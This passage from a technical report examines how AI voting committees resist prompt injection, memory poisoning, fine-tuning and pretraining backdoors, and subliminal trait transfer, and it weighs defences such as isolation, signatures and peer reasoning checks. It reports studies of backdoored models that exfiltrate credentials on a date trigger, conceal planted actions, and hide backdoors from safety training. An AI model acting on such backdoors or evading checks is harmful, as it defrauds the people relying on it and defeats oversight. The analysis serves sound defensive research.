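| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding | 7.03% on one attempt, 2.09% with safeguards | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% on one attempt, 78.6% within 200 | VentureBeat |

The success of prompt injection depends on the setting as well as the model. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, according to VentureBeat, but attacks often succeeded in a graphical interface. Claude Opus 4.8 did far worse in a browser than in coding, with an attack success rate of 31.5% before safeguards. Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Opus 5, the successor to Opus 4.8, in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

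A model's vulnerability also depends on its version. The Hacker News (2026) reports that one class of direct attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. A company that keeps an old model on its committee to save money therefore keeps that model's weaknesses. OpenAI describes its newer GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust" than GPT-5.6 Sol. But The Decoder notes that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

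A low success rate may only mean that the attack was weak. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to find injections and ran it against GPT-5.1 on a copy of the competition. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) also trains an attacking model, which broke models it had not been trained against. A standard fixed attack scored 0% in all but one comparison, where it scored 3.6%.

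Most of these tests measure whether an agent takes a forbidden action, such as sending out private data. Getting a reviewer to write "approve" instead of "reject" may be easier, since both are answers it is allowed to give. A company would have to measure how often injection succeeds against its own committee.

### How many members read the text

For a given success rate, the damage depends mainly on how many members read the injected text. Suppose the invoice is fraudulent, honest members reject it 80% of the time, and each member that reads the hidden sentence follows it with probability q. The table gives the probability that the committee rejects the invoice.

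| Who reads the sentence | q = 0.1 | q = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| One member | 0.977 | 0.969 |
| All nine, each following or resisting independently | 0.924 | 0.645 |
| All nine, following or resisting together | 0.882 | 0.686 |

With one reader and q = 0.3, the committee has nine honest members 70% of the time and eight the rest of the time, so its accuracy is 0.7 × 0.980 + 0.3 × 0.944 = 0.969. If all nine read the sentence and respond independently, each is right with probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and the committee needs five of the nine to be right. If they respond together, the attack controls either every vote or none, so the accuracy is 0.7 × 0.980 = 0.686.

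Correlation between members does more harm when attacks rarely work. If members respond independently, these attacks corrupt only one or two at a time, and the others outvote them. If members respond together, an attack that works corrupts them all. When attacks often work, independent responses leave several corrupted votes on almost every invoice, while joint responses leave the votes on most invoices untouched. Independent and joint responses do about equal harm at q = 0.25.

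Many of the rates that developers now report are far below that point. When q is small, the committee's accuracy falls by about 0.04q with one reader, 0.33q with nine independent readers and 0.98q with nine that respond together. An attack that works 1% of the time lowers accuracy by about 0.04 percentage points with one reader and about one percentage point with nine that respond together. Restricting which members read the supplier's text can therefore protect the committee more than making each member much more resistant.

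### Whether one injection works on many members

Members that run the same model probably follow or resist the same injected texts much of the time. Dziemian and colleagues reran a sample of successful attacks. On the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again on the same model, even though fewer than one in 20 of the original attempts had succeeded. That implies a correlation of roughly 0.5 between two runs of one model on the same injected text. Nine copies of a robust model will usually all resist, but once an attacker finds a text that one copy follows, several others will probably follow it too.

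Using different models gives more protection, though how much depends on the attack. Dziemian and colleagues also tried the successful attacks on all the other models. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked on each of the others between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Their explanation is that an attack must exploit something basic in how models follow instructions to defeat strong safety training, while cruder attacks exploit weaknesses of particular models.

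These transfer rates may be somewhat inflated, because participants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model before trying it on the next. Even so, if nine different models each independently followed an injected sentence with probability 0.44, the payment committee would reject only 37% of the fraudulent invoices that carried it. One family of nearly identical attacks in the competition worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios.

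The asymmetry also affects the choice of members. Suppose a committee combines five robust models with four weak ones, and a crude injection works on all the weak models and none of the robust ones. All five robust members must then reject the payment to stop it, which happens 33% of the time. Replacing the weak members with robust ones would help against this attack, even if the new members' mistakes on ordinary invoices were more like those of the other five.

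Qiao and colleagues likewise observed that, in a group chat of small models, a prompt that worked on one agent was likely to work on the others. They ran each test only three to five times, so their result adds little to the competition's evidence.

A shared source can mislead different models even if it contains no instruction. In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) altered research data sets and placed them where AI agents would find them while investigating questions such as whether self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. The agents presented the false finding without any warning in 62.0% of runs with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 55.3% with Claude Opus 4.7 and 31.3% with GPT-5.5. They flagged the manipulation in 6% of runs.

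A vote among these three agents would not have helped. Even if the data misled each agent independently at those rates, it would have misled at least two of the three 49.5% of the time, almost exactly the average rate for a single agent (49.56%). But when Gyevnár and colleagues had the agents audit where each data set came from and compare it with related ones, the rate at which the data misled them fell to zero.

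### Injection that stays in memory

Some members keep a memory, a store of notes from past requests. When a new request arrives, a search program adds the most similar notes to the member's context. A note planted once can therefore reach a member many times. If the nine members share a store, the note can reach all of them. Separate stores don't help much if all nine read the original invoice and each saved its own version of the false statement.

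The note can look like an ordinary fact rather than an attack. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) added plainly worded false statements to an assistant's memory, such as that the user had 15 playlists instead of 20. The false notes made up 1.2% of the memory, and the assistant's accuracy on a standard memory test fell from 0.850 to 0.300. A filter that caught 83% of indirect injections in other tests rejected none of the 360 false notes. Filters look for signs of an instruction, and these notes contained none. A filter would have needed access to the correct answers to recognize the notes as false.

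Karunanidhi then tried ranking notes from untrusted channels lower in the search results. At the default setting this had no measurable effect, because the attacker had phrased the false notes to resemble the questions. A stronger setting raised accuracy to 0.700 in a test where most untrusted notes were harmless. But when the correct information came from untrusted channels, the same setting excluded it, and accuracy fell to 0.042. A payment committee would face this problem constantly, because suppliers provide much of the information it needs about them.

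A company can also control who writes to the store. Sharma (2026) proves in *SMSR* that no fixed filter that looks only at a note's content can guarantee protection against an attacker who adapts to it. The proof assumes that an attacker can always write a natural-sounding note close enough to the question for the search to find it. Sharma's system therefore adds a cryptographic signature to each note when the assistant saves it, and ignores notes without a valid one. In tests on 15 invented questions about company policy, signatures cut the success rate of malicious notes written directly into the database from 93–100% to zero.

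Signatures did not stop a legitimate user from getting the assistant to save a false note, because the system signed that note like any other. A fraudulent supplier's invoice would enter the committee's memory in the same way.

### Giving each member a different part of the input

If a company can't recognize the malicious text, it can limit how many members the text reaches. Sharma describes two earlier systems that do this for searches over a fixed collection of documents. RobustRAG uses a general method called isolate-then-aggregate: it divides the documents it retrieves into separate groups, has a model answer from each group alone, and combines the answers. ReliabilityRAG builds on this by checking which documents contradict one another and looking for the largest set without contradictions.

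When each committee member reads a different document, a malicious document can change only the vote of the member that reads it. Suppose nine members reject a payment by seven votes to two, and two of the documents were malicious. Even if both documents turned an approval into a rejection, the committee would have rejected the payment five to four without them. This holds whatever the documents contain and however easily the models follow instructions. The rejection may still be wrong, but the two malicious documents did not decide it.

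Isolation gives each member less information. A member that sees only the invoice, for example, can't tell whether the goods arrived. If isolation lowers each member's accuracy from 80% to 70%, the committee's accuracy on clean requests falls from 98% to 90%. Suppose an injection works 30% of the time and fools either all or none of the members when they read everything. Isolation then raises overall accuracy only if at least about 30% of requests carry an injection. Few companies face attacks that often, but isolation can be justified at much lower rates because an undetected fraud may cost far more than a wrongly delayed payment.

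A cheaper compromise for the payment committee is to have only one member read the free text, while ordinary software extracts the amount, the date and the account number for all nine. The committee then matches the first row of the table above, with an accuracy of 0.969 on fraudulent invoices when q is 0.3. The other eight members would miss any legitimate explanation in the notes, so this works best if their decisions rarely depend on one.

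Fixed groups don't work well for memory, because an attacker who can keep adding notes may eventually place one in every group. Sharma's second defence uses random samples instead. It retrieves the 20 most relevant notes, draws five of them at random, and has the model answer from those five. It repeats this five times and takes a vote. If one of the 20 notes is malicious, each sample contains it with probability 5/20 = 0.25. The attacker needs at least three contaminated samples out of five, and the probability of that is

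10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ = 0.104.

The calculation assumes the worst case, in which a malicious note always misleads the model if it appears in the input. In 450 trials the attack succeeded 8.0% of the time, just below the bound. Drawing random samples reduced accuracy on ordinary questions from 90% to 85%, and it requires running the model five times per question.

The protection weakens quickly as the attacker adds notes. With three malicious notes among the 20, a sample contains at least one of them 60% of the time, and the bound rises to 68%. Sharma did not test that case, but with a smaller store of 13 notes, three of them malicious, the attack succeeded 92.7% of the time. Increasing the number of runs from five to nine would lower the bound to 4.9% with one malicious note but raise it to 74% with three, because three malicious notes contaminate most samples and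 a larger vote follows the majority of samples more reliably.

Sharma also tested a simpler defence, which produces one answer with the memory and one without it, and discards the first if the two differ. The attack succeeded 3.8% of the time against this defence, less often than against random sampling. But the simpler defence offers no guarantee, and it discards any true information that only the memory contains. Random sampling is therefore most attractive to a company that needs a bound on the risk and can limit how many notes any one outsider adds.

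### When identical false answers beat varied honest ones

A vote on free-text answers needs a rule for deciding which answers are the same. The simplest is to compare the exact text, and Sharma shows that this can fail badly. A malicious note contains one specific claim, such as a spending limit of $50,000, and the model tends to repeat it in the same words. Without the note, the model may say that it doesn't know, and word this differently each time. Two identical false answers then beat three honest ones that mean the same thing in different words. Sharma calls this the consistent minority effect.

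In a test on 15 questions, the attack succeeded 93.3% of the time when the program compared exact text and 13.3% when another model first sorted the same answers by their verdict. The second figure was lucky. Over 450 trials, sorting by verdict gave a success rate of 37.8%, so the improvement is large but smaller than the first test suggests. (These tests used a store of 11 notes, which is why the rate is higher than the 8.0% for 20.)

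The sorting model labelled each answer "correct", "malicious" or "neither". But a company rarely knows the correct answer, and wouldn't need a vote if it did. It could instead have a model group answers that mean the same thing, without judging whether they are true. The payment committee doesn't need a sorting model because its members can answer only "approve" or "reject". A company that also needs explanations can collect them in a separate field that the counting program ignores.

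### Injection aimed at a judge

If a judge picks or writes the final answer, it reads the members' answers, and an instruction in one of them can influence it. An attacker who reaches a single member may therefore determine the result, even if the other eight are honest. The judge is also exposed if it reads the original material. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (McHugh, Šekrst and Cefalu, 2025) mentions researchers who hid instructions in their academic papers to get favorable reviews from AI reviewing systems.

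*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) provides the closest measurements. Paul and Nandy built a system of six agents that analyzes financial documents. Five specialists retrieve documents, run calculations, analyze the results, check compliance and write the output, while an orchestrator assigns the tasks and combines the results. They tested 14 kinds of injection with 50 texts each, and 31.2% of the attempts made an agent act outside its role. Injections in documents and other tool output succeeded most often, 43% of the time, compared with 19% for injections in the user's own input.

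Two of the 14 kinds resemble an attack on a judge. In one, a compromised agent puts instructions in its answer to manipulate the agent that receives it, and this worked 36% of the time. In the other, a compromised agent's output corrupts the step where the orchestrator combines the results, which worked 28% of the time.

Suppose one member of the payment committee reads the injected invoice and follows it with probability 0.3, and the judge then follows that member's answer with probability 0.28, the lower figure. If the judge otherwise decides as well as a majority vote, the committee rejects 89% of the fraudulent invoices that carry the injection, compared with 97% under a plain vote. A rate of 28% is probably too high for current models, because Paul and Nandy used three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B) and report the highest rate among them for each kind of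 attack.

They then added four defences outside the models. Each agent signs its messages and records where their content came from. A filter between agents checks the format and length of each message and looks for instructions. Each agent can use only the tools its role requires, and a monitor watches for unusual patterns of communication. Together these reduced the overall success rate to 4.2%, according to the paper, although its figures for the four categories of attack average 3.2% when weighted by the number of attacks. Attackers who adapt to the defences would probably succeed more often than the fixed set of texts did.

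Signed messages alone reduced injection between agents from 31% to 2.8%, but they may not help a committee as much, because a member that has followed an injected instruction can still sign its answer correctly. The signature only proves which member sent the answer. The filter and the limits on tools address the problem more directly. A reviewer that can only return a vote can't send money or change a supplier's bank details, even if the invoice contains instructions to do so.

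The safest judge would receive only the members' votes and perhaps some numbers, which can't carry an instruction. But it could then do little more than count the votes. A judge that also reads the members' reasons can notice that five approvals all rest on the same strange sentence in the invoice, but that sentence may have influenced the reasons it reads.

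## Poisoned fine-tuning data

Unlike prompt injection, poisoned fine-tuning data changes the member's weights. Suppose the company fine-tunes its payment reviewers on 20,000 past requests, each paired with the decision staff recorded. Anyone who can add requests to that collection or alter the decisions can influence how the reviewers vote for as long as the company uses them.

### How planted examples install a behaviour

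The attacker contributes pairs of inputs and answers to the fine-tuning data. In the simplest case, each input contains a cue, such as an unusual payment reference, and the answer is "approve" even though the rest of the request points to rejection. The attacker doesn't need to see the model or know how the company trains it.

Fine-tuning goes through the examples in small batches and adjusts the weights to make each recorded answer more probable. An example's effect on the weights is roughly proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives the recorded answer. A poisoned example with p = 0.01 therefore has about 20 times the effect of a clean example with p = 0.95.

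The model learns to link the cue to "approve", which gives it a backdoor with the cue as its trigger. A general tendency to approve would also make the poisoned answers more probable, but training on the thousands of clean examples that end in "reject" would counteract it. No clean example contains the cue, so the clean data doesn't counteract the link. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) reports that models generally learn poisoned examples more easily than benign ones. However, some benign examples are just as easy to learn, so a company can't isolate the poison simply by removing whatever the model learned best.

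The recorded answers in poisoned data can all be correct. A supplier could put the same odd phrase in every legitimate invoice, which staff rightly approve, and later use the phrase in a fraudulent one. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley et al., 2025) calls this a clean-label attack, because a person checking the examples would agree with every answer. It is probably weaker here than an attack that uses wrong answers, since the rest of a legitimate invoice already points to approval and the model is less likely to learn to rely on the phrase.

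Ordinary tests miss a backdoor because their questions rarely contain the trigger. If one request in a thousand contains it, a random sample of 500 requests will include no triggered request 61% of the time. A backdoor can even raise a model's test score if the company sets aside part of the poisoned collection for testing. Some test requests then contain the trigger and list the attacker's answer as the correct one, so the backdoored model gets credit for giving it.

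Searching the data for strange words may not help either. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger is the length of the input, and 90 poisoned examples were enough for the attack to succeed 91% of the time on average. In *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026), the trigger is the date. The models carried out software tasks correctly, but once the year in the system prompt reached 2026, they also sent the user's credentials to an outside address. A committee with such a backdoor could pass every test run before the trigger date and still fail afterward.

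### How researchers measure a backdoor

Three measures describe how well a backdoor works and how well it stays hidden.

- Attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger on which the model shows the planted behaviour.
- Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger on which the model doesn't show it.
- Near-trigger accuracy is the share of inputs with a similar but different cue on which the model doesn't show it.

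The attacker wants all three measures to be high. If the trigger is one particular payment reference, low near-trigger accuracy means other odd references also produce approvals, which makes the fault easier to discover by accident. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) defines the measures this way. Other researchers use "clean accuracy" for the share of ordinary questions that the model answers correctly. The two versions of clean accuracy can differ a lot, since a model may never show the planted behaviour and still answer many questions wrongly.

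Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, to answer harmful requests only when the trigger was present. It had an attack success rate of 96%, a clean accuracy of 100% and a near-trigger accuracy of 93%. On 100 easy science questions, it scored 75%, compared with 50% for a model fine-tuned without the poison and 95% for the original. A company choosing between the two fine-tuned models on this test would have picked the backdoored one. Souly and colleagues suggest that the poisoned data may have helped because it was more varied. Part of the drop from the original came from both fine-tuned models' trouble with answering in single letters.

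### Backdoors and general shifts

Poisoning can also change a model's behaviour across all inputs. A reviewer might become more lenient with all suppliers, or a model that summarises political news might lean towards one party. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, distinguish backdoors from "safety alignment drift", a general change in what the model refuses or permits. They found that even benign fine-tuning examples can cause drift, so drift alone doesn't prove that anyone attacked the model.

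Ordinary tests can detect a general loss of quality, and the company can then replace the member or give its vote less weight. A shift of opinion is harder to detect on questions with no agreed answer, because the new opinion can't be marked wrong. To detect it, the company would need to compare the model's answers before and after fine-tuning.

Pallakonda and colleagues showed that the same poisoned examples can produce a backdoor that stays hidden or one that often appears without its trigger, depending on the clean data around them. They varied the numbers of poisoned and benign examples separately over 161 training runs. When the poisoned examples didn't outnumber the benign ones, 31 of the 36 models that learned the backdoor showed it on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered benign ones, only 7 of 27 models stayed within that limit. The model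 learns from benign examples when to behave normally, which helps keep the backdoor hidden.

### The number of poisoned examples matters more than their share

Researchers used to describe poisoning as a percentage of the training data, and a fixed percentage becomes a very large amount of text as models grow. Souly and colleagues tested whether an attacker needs a fixed share. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, which made eight set-ups. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each set-up's data and ran each combination three times, for 72 models in all.

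The poisoned documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger. Each began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. Souly and colleagues measured success by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and a rise of more than 50 meant noticeably degraded text.

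With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model, which was trained on over 20 times as much clean text, but this difference in share had almost no effect.

In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They directly varied the share of poisoned examples, from 0.1% to 5%. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples had similar attack success rates. However, packing many poisoned examples into one batch made each of them less effective, possibly because the model needs a certain number of separate weight adjustments to learn the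 behaviour.

In fine-tuning too, the number of poisoned examples the attack needed changed little as the data set grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The training data mixed ordinary instructions, harmful requests with refusals, and harmful requests with the trigger and a harmful answer. Clean accuracy and near-trigger accuracy both stayed high.

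They repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, where the attack needed more examples than it did with Llama. They also taught GPT-3.5-turbo to switch languages. Success rates passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the data set contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. According to a formula they fitted to these results, increasing the data set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number of poisoned examples needed for a given success rate by only about five. Other formulas might fit equally well. Training settings can matter much more than data volume. Raising the learning rate, which controls how far each batch moves the weights, cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20.

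A likely reason for the pattern is that clean examples don't contain the trigger. Adding 50,000 ordinary invoices gives the model more practice with ordinary invoices, but none of them trains it to ignore the odd payment reference.

The number itself depends on the behaviour. The table lists what different attacks needed.

| Study | Planted behaviour | Poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Gibberish after the trigger | 250 worked, 100 did not |
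| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo | Switch from English to German | 50 to 90 for 80% success |
| *MetaBackdoor* | A behaviour triggered by input length | 90 for 91% success on average |
| Pallakonda and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | A hidden action alongside the requested one | None worked below 750; common from about 1,000 |

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns against reading too much into the figure of 250 documents. The attack trained models to produce gibberish, and the largest model was far smaller than today's leading ones, so the result doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model a complex policy for stealing data. Approving a payment is a simple behaviour, so the lower counts may be the better guide for a payment committee, though none of these studies tested one.

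Near the threshold, whether a model acquires the backdoor depends on chance. In one of Pallakonda and colleagues' set-ups, four runs with the same data ended with almost identical training losses, but attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. If the company fine-tunes each member separately on the same poisoned collection, some members may acquire the backdoor and others may not. If it fine-tunes one model and makes nine copies, either all nine members have the backdoor or none do.

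### Whether later training removes a backdoor

Developers usually train a model further after each stage, but early evidence suggested that this later training, even when clean, often doesn't remove the effects of poisoned data. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues gave models from the Claude family backdoors, including one that made the model write vulnerable code when the prompt stated a certain year. The backdoors survived standard safety training, particularly in larger models and in those that had learned to reason in a hidden scratchpad. Adversarial training, which trains the model on inputs that provoke the bad behaviour, tended to make it better at hiding the backdoor. Hubinger and colleagues controlled the whole training process, so their experiment showed that a backdoor can persist, but not whether an outsider could plant one.

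Souly and colleagues found their own backdoors easier to remove. When they placed all the poison at the start of fine-tuning Llama, training on enough clean examples afterwards brought the attack success rate close to zero. With GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 examples of German questions answered in English cut the language-switching backdoor's success rate to below 30%, and similar training almost eliminated the backdoor from Pythia. These corrective examples directly opposed the planted behaviour, so a company that doesn't know what the backdoor does would have trouble choosing them.

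Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test since then in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned, and then turned them into agents that operate a computer through typed commands. All the later training used clean data. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program from an attacker's server.

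In the strongest version of the attack, the trigger was an ordinary file path containing a particular company's name, and the poisoned documents stated the rule in plain prose, like technical documentation. For 92.0% of prompts, the largest agent, with 4 billion parameters, ran the attacker's program at least once in 32 attempts after supervised fine-tuning. The rate was 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning, so later training had practically no effect. The final rate was 51.9% for the middle-sized model and 13.1% for the smallest, so the attack worked better on larger models. Documents that imitated conversations instead of stating the rule reached only 3.2% with the largest model. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training overwrites a habit of responding more easily than something the model has learned as a fact.

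The 92.7% figure is the share of prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts succeeds, so it overstates the danger to a vote. One success is enough for an attacker who needs a single command to go through, but winning a vote among nine members requires several of them to follow the trigger on the same request. The average success rate of a single attempt can be anywhere from about 8% to 92.7%. The other members would usually outvote the backdoor if that rate were near 8%, but rarely could if it were near 92.7%.

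The attack was also much weaker, at 10.5%, when the trigger was a rare string. In a separate run with this kind of trigger, cutting the poison from about 500,000 documents to 2,500 lowered the final rate from 20.0% to 1.4%. Planting a behaviour that survives all later training therefore seems to take far more than 250 documents, at least for an action this specific and models this small.

For a committee, poison in pretraining is harder to contain than poison in fine-tuning. The company could fine-tune nine copies of one base model on nine separate, carefully checked data sets, and all nine could still carry a backdoor from the base model.

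### Traits passed on through generated data

Companies often fine-tune cheaper models on examples written by one strong model, called the teacher. If five committee members learn from the same teacher, they will tend to copy its visible mistakes. They may also copy traits that nobody can see in the examples.

Cloud and colleagues first showed in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that a student model can acquire a teacher model's trait from training data that never mentions it. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), they gave the teacher a trait, for example by instructing it to love cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned the student on those numbers and asked it about animals. The student had often acquired the teacher's preference. The effect was most consistent when the teacher and student came from the same original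 model.

Vir and Bhatnagar (2025), in *Subliminal Corruption*, tested how much of this data it takes to transmit a harmful trait. They trained one copy of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to correct users' false statements and another to agree with them. The agreeable copy, which agreed with false statements more than 90% of the time, then generated 10,000 sequences of random numbers. Vir and Bhatnagar removed sequences containing numbers with negative associations, such as 666, and fine-tuned copies of the corrective model on between 100 and 8,000 of the remaining sequences.

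The students' rate of agreeing with false statements jumped to about 94% at about 250 sequences, a rise of more than 50 percentage points, and then stayed roughly level. The students also became worse on other measures, such as truthfulness and helpfulness. Part of that loss apparently came from fine-tuning a small model on lists of numbers, rather than from the teacher's trait. Control students, trained on numbers from the original GPT-2, also declined on public benchmarks, and reasoning scores fell by about 25% in every group. A program scored each answer by its similarity to a reference answer, which is a crude way to judge agreement or truthfulness. The threshold of 250 sequences may not apply to larger models.

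*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) suggests that the trait depends on a single direction in the teacher's internal activity, a fixed pattern that pushes its outputs one way. Removing this direction while the teacher generated data eliminated nearly all of the effect. Adding the direction to a model that had no instruction about the trait was enough to transmit the trait. This may explain why a shared origin matters, since a direction is more likely to have the same meaning in two models built from the same base.

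*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that the effect comes from LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. Even if that is right, the effect still matters, because many companies use LoRA for its low cost. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students can also acquire traits that are only related to the teacher's, so a test for the original trait may miss what the student learned. But traits don't seem to grow stronger as one generation of models trains the next. The seven traits tested in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) usually faded or held steady, and in the few runs where a trait grew stronger, the model's writing deteriorated.

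Filtering the training examples can't protect the committee from a trait the examples don't visibly contain. Using different teachers, or students from a different model family than the teacher, is more promising because it reduces the chance that all the members acquire the same trait. The company can also ask the finished members directly about suppliers, currencies and other subjects where a hidden preference would matter.

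### How a dormant backdoor earns voting weight

A backdoored member behaves well until the trigger appears, so a committee that weights votes by test results may give it extra influence. When members err independently, the best weight for a member with accuracy p is its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). A member that is right 80% of the time gets a weight of ln 4 ≈ 1.39, and one that is right 95% of the time gets ln 19 ≈ 2.94, a little more than twice as much.

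Suppose two of the nine payment reviewers have a backdoor and score 95% on tests, while the seven honest ones score 80%. On a triggered request, the backdoored members contribute 2 × 2.94 = 5.89 to the wrong side. If five honest members are right and two are wrong, the right side has 6.93 and the wrong side has 5.89 + 2.77 = 8.66, so the committee is wrong. Six honest members must be right, and the probability of that is

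7 × 0.8⁶ × 0.2 + 0.8⁷ = 0.577.

With equal weights, five are enough, and the probability is 0.852. The table gives the accuracy on triggered requests for other numbers of backdoored members.

| Backdoored members, 95% on tests | Honest members, 80% on tests | Equal weights | Log-odds weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.944 | 0.797 |
| 2 | 7 | 0.852 | 0.577 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.655 | 0 |

Together, three backdoored members outweigh the six honest ones, so they decide the answer to every triggered request even though they are only a third of the committee.

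On requests without the trigger, the weights raise accuracy slightly, from 99.2% to 99.5% with two backdoored members. If fewer than about 1.1% of requests carry the trigger, the weighted committee makes fewer mistakes overall than it would without weights. But the attacker chooses which requests carry the trigger and can save it for the largest payments, so fewer mistakes don't necessarily mean smaller losses.

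A gap in test scores this large is plausible if the company compares a fine-tuned model with general ones. In Pallakonda and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-4B took the right action on 57.3% of tasks before fine-tuning and 88.0% after fine-tuning on poisoned data. Fine-tuning on clean data raised the score about as much, to 87.7%. If a company used the first two figures as p, the log-odds rule would give the backdoored model almost seven times the weight of the original. Capping each member's weight would limit the damage, as would capping the combined weight of members that share training data. Rules that learn their weights from ordinary votes, or rely on members' stated confidence, can have the same weakness.

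If five of the nine members share the poisoned fine-tune, weights no longer matter, because those five can approve every triggered request by themselves. On all other requests, if every member is right 80% of the time, the committee is right 98.0% of the time. With one triggered request in a thousand, its overall accuracy falls only to 97.9%, a drop that no routine check would detect.

Dividing the training data among the members can help, because the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. If 250 poisoned examples are spread randomly through the data and each of the nine members trains on a different ninth, each trains on about 28 of them. That is below the 50 to 90 it took to poison GPT-3.5-turbo in the language-switching experiment, although fewer are enough for other models and settings. Dividing the data also leaves each member with less clean data to learn from. Dividing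 it by supplier would undo this dilution by giving one member all of a malicious supplier's examples, but that might be acceptable because the other eight could outvote it.

### Checking one another's reasoning

A backdoor links a trigger directly to an answer, so the member's written reasoning may not support the answer it gives. A member reviewing a payment might note that the goods never arrived, conclude that the company shouldn't pay, and then vote "approve". In *PeerGuard*, Fan and Li (2025) have committee members check one another's answers for such mismatches.

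Each member solves the question in numbered steps, following a worked example that prompts it to examine every option before choosing. The members then exchange answers, and each evaluates whether it agrees with the other's answer and whether the other's final choice follows from the steps given. A contradiction marks the answer as suspicious. This check requires neither knowledge of the trigger nor retraining.

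Fan and Li tested pairs of members running GPT-4o or Llama 3 70B on multiple-choice questions from four collections. The backdoor was meant to make a member choose option C when a trigger appeared in the question, and without the defence it worked at least 92% of the time.

| Setting | Triggered answers flagged | Ordinary answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Both members backdoored | 77–97% | 0.5–8% |
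| One backdoored, one clean | 80–96% | 0.5–7% |
| Both clean | Not applicable | 0.5–7% |

Without the worked example, telling the members to think step by step before the exchange caught 39% to 77% of the backdoored answers, so the example helped considerably. The check worked about as well when both members had the backdoor, because the backdoor controlled which option a member picked but did not impair its ability to review the other member's answer.

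This check could protect even a committee with a corrupted majority, because the majority barrier doesn't apply to rules that use the members' reasoning. Suppose five of the nine payment reviewers are backdoored, the check catches each triggered vote with probability 0.85, and the committee discards the votes it catches. Assume also that the check never flags an honest vote and that a tie counts as an error. If the check catches each triggered vote independently, accuracy on triggered requests rises from zero to 75%. If it catches all five or none, as may happen with five copies of one model, accuracy rises to 70%.

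These figures may be too optimistic for poisoned training data. Fan and Li didn't fine-tune any model. They planted their backdoors through instructions and a few examples in the prompt, so the model's normal reasoning stayed intact and only its final choice changed. They also tested only pairs, although the method extends to larger groups.

The check fails when the reasoning supports the wrong answer. An attacker who writes the training examples can include a plausible explanation with each one, such as that the supplier delivered the goods in an earlier shipment. The fine-tuned member may then learn to give the explanation along with the approval, leaving no contradiction to find. Pallakonda and colleagues' models learned to leave the hidden action out of their replies without any special effort by the attacker. The replies in their training data never mentioned it, and neither did the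 models in the main tests. A general shift of opinion can also escape the check, because a member that has become lenient may give reasons that match its vote.

Another member can catch a consistent but false explanation only by comparing it with the delivery records. The reviewer must get those records from a source other than the suspect member, and must not share that member's backdoor or bias.

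## Tampered weights, adapters and model files

A company can check all its training data and still run a corrupted member, because other people usually prepared most of the files the member runs on. A payment reviewer might combine an open-weight model from one developer, an invoice-reading adapter from a stranger and serving software from an open-source project. Any of these suppliers, or anyone who gained access to their accounts, could change how the reviewer votes.

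### From the developer to a running member

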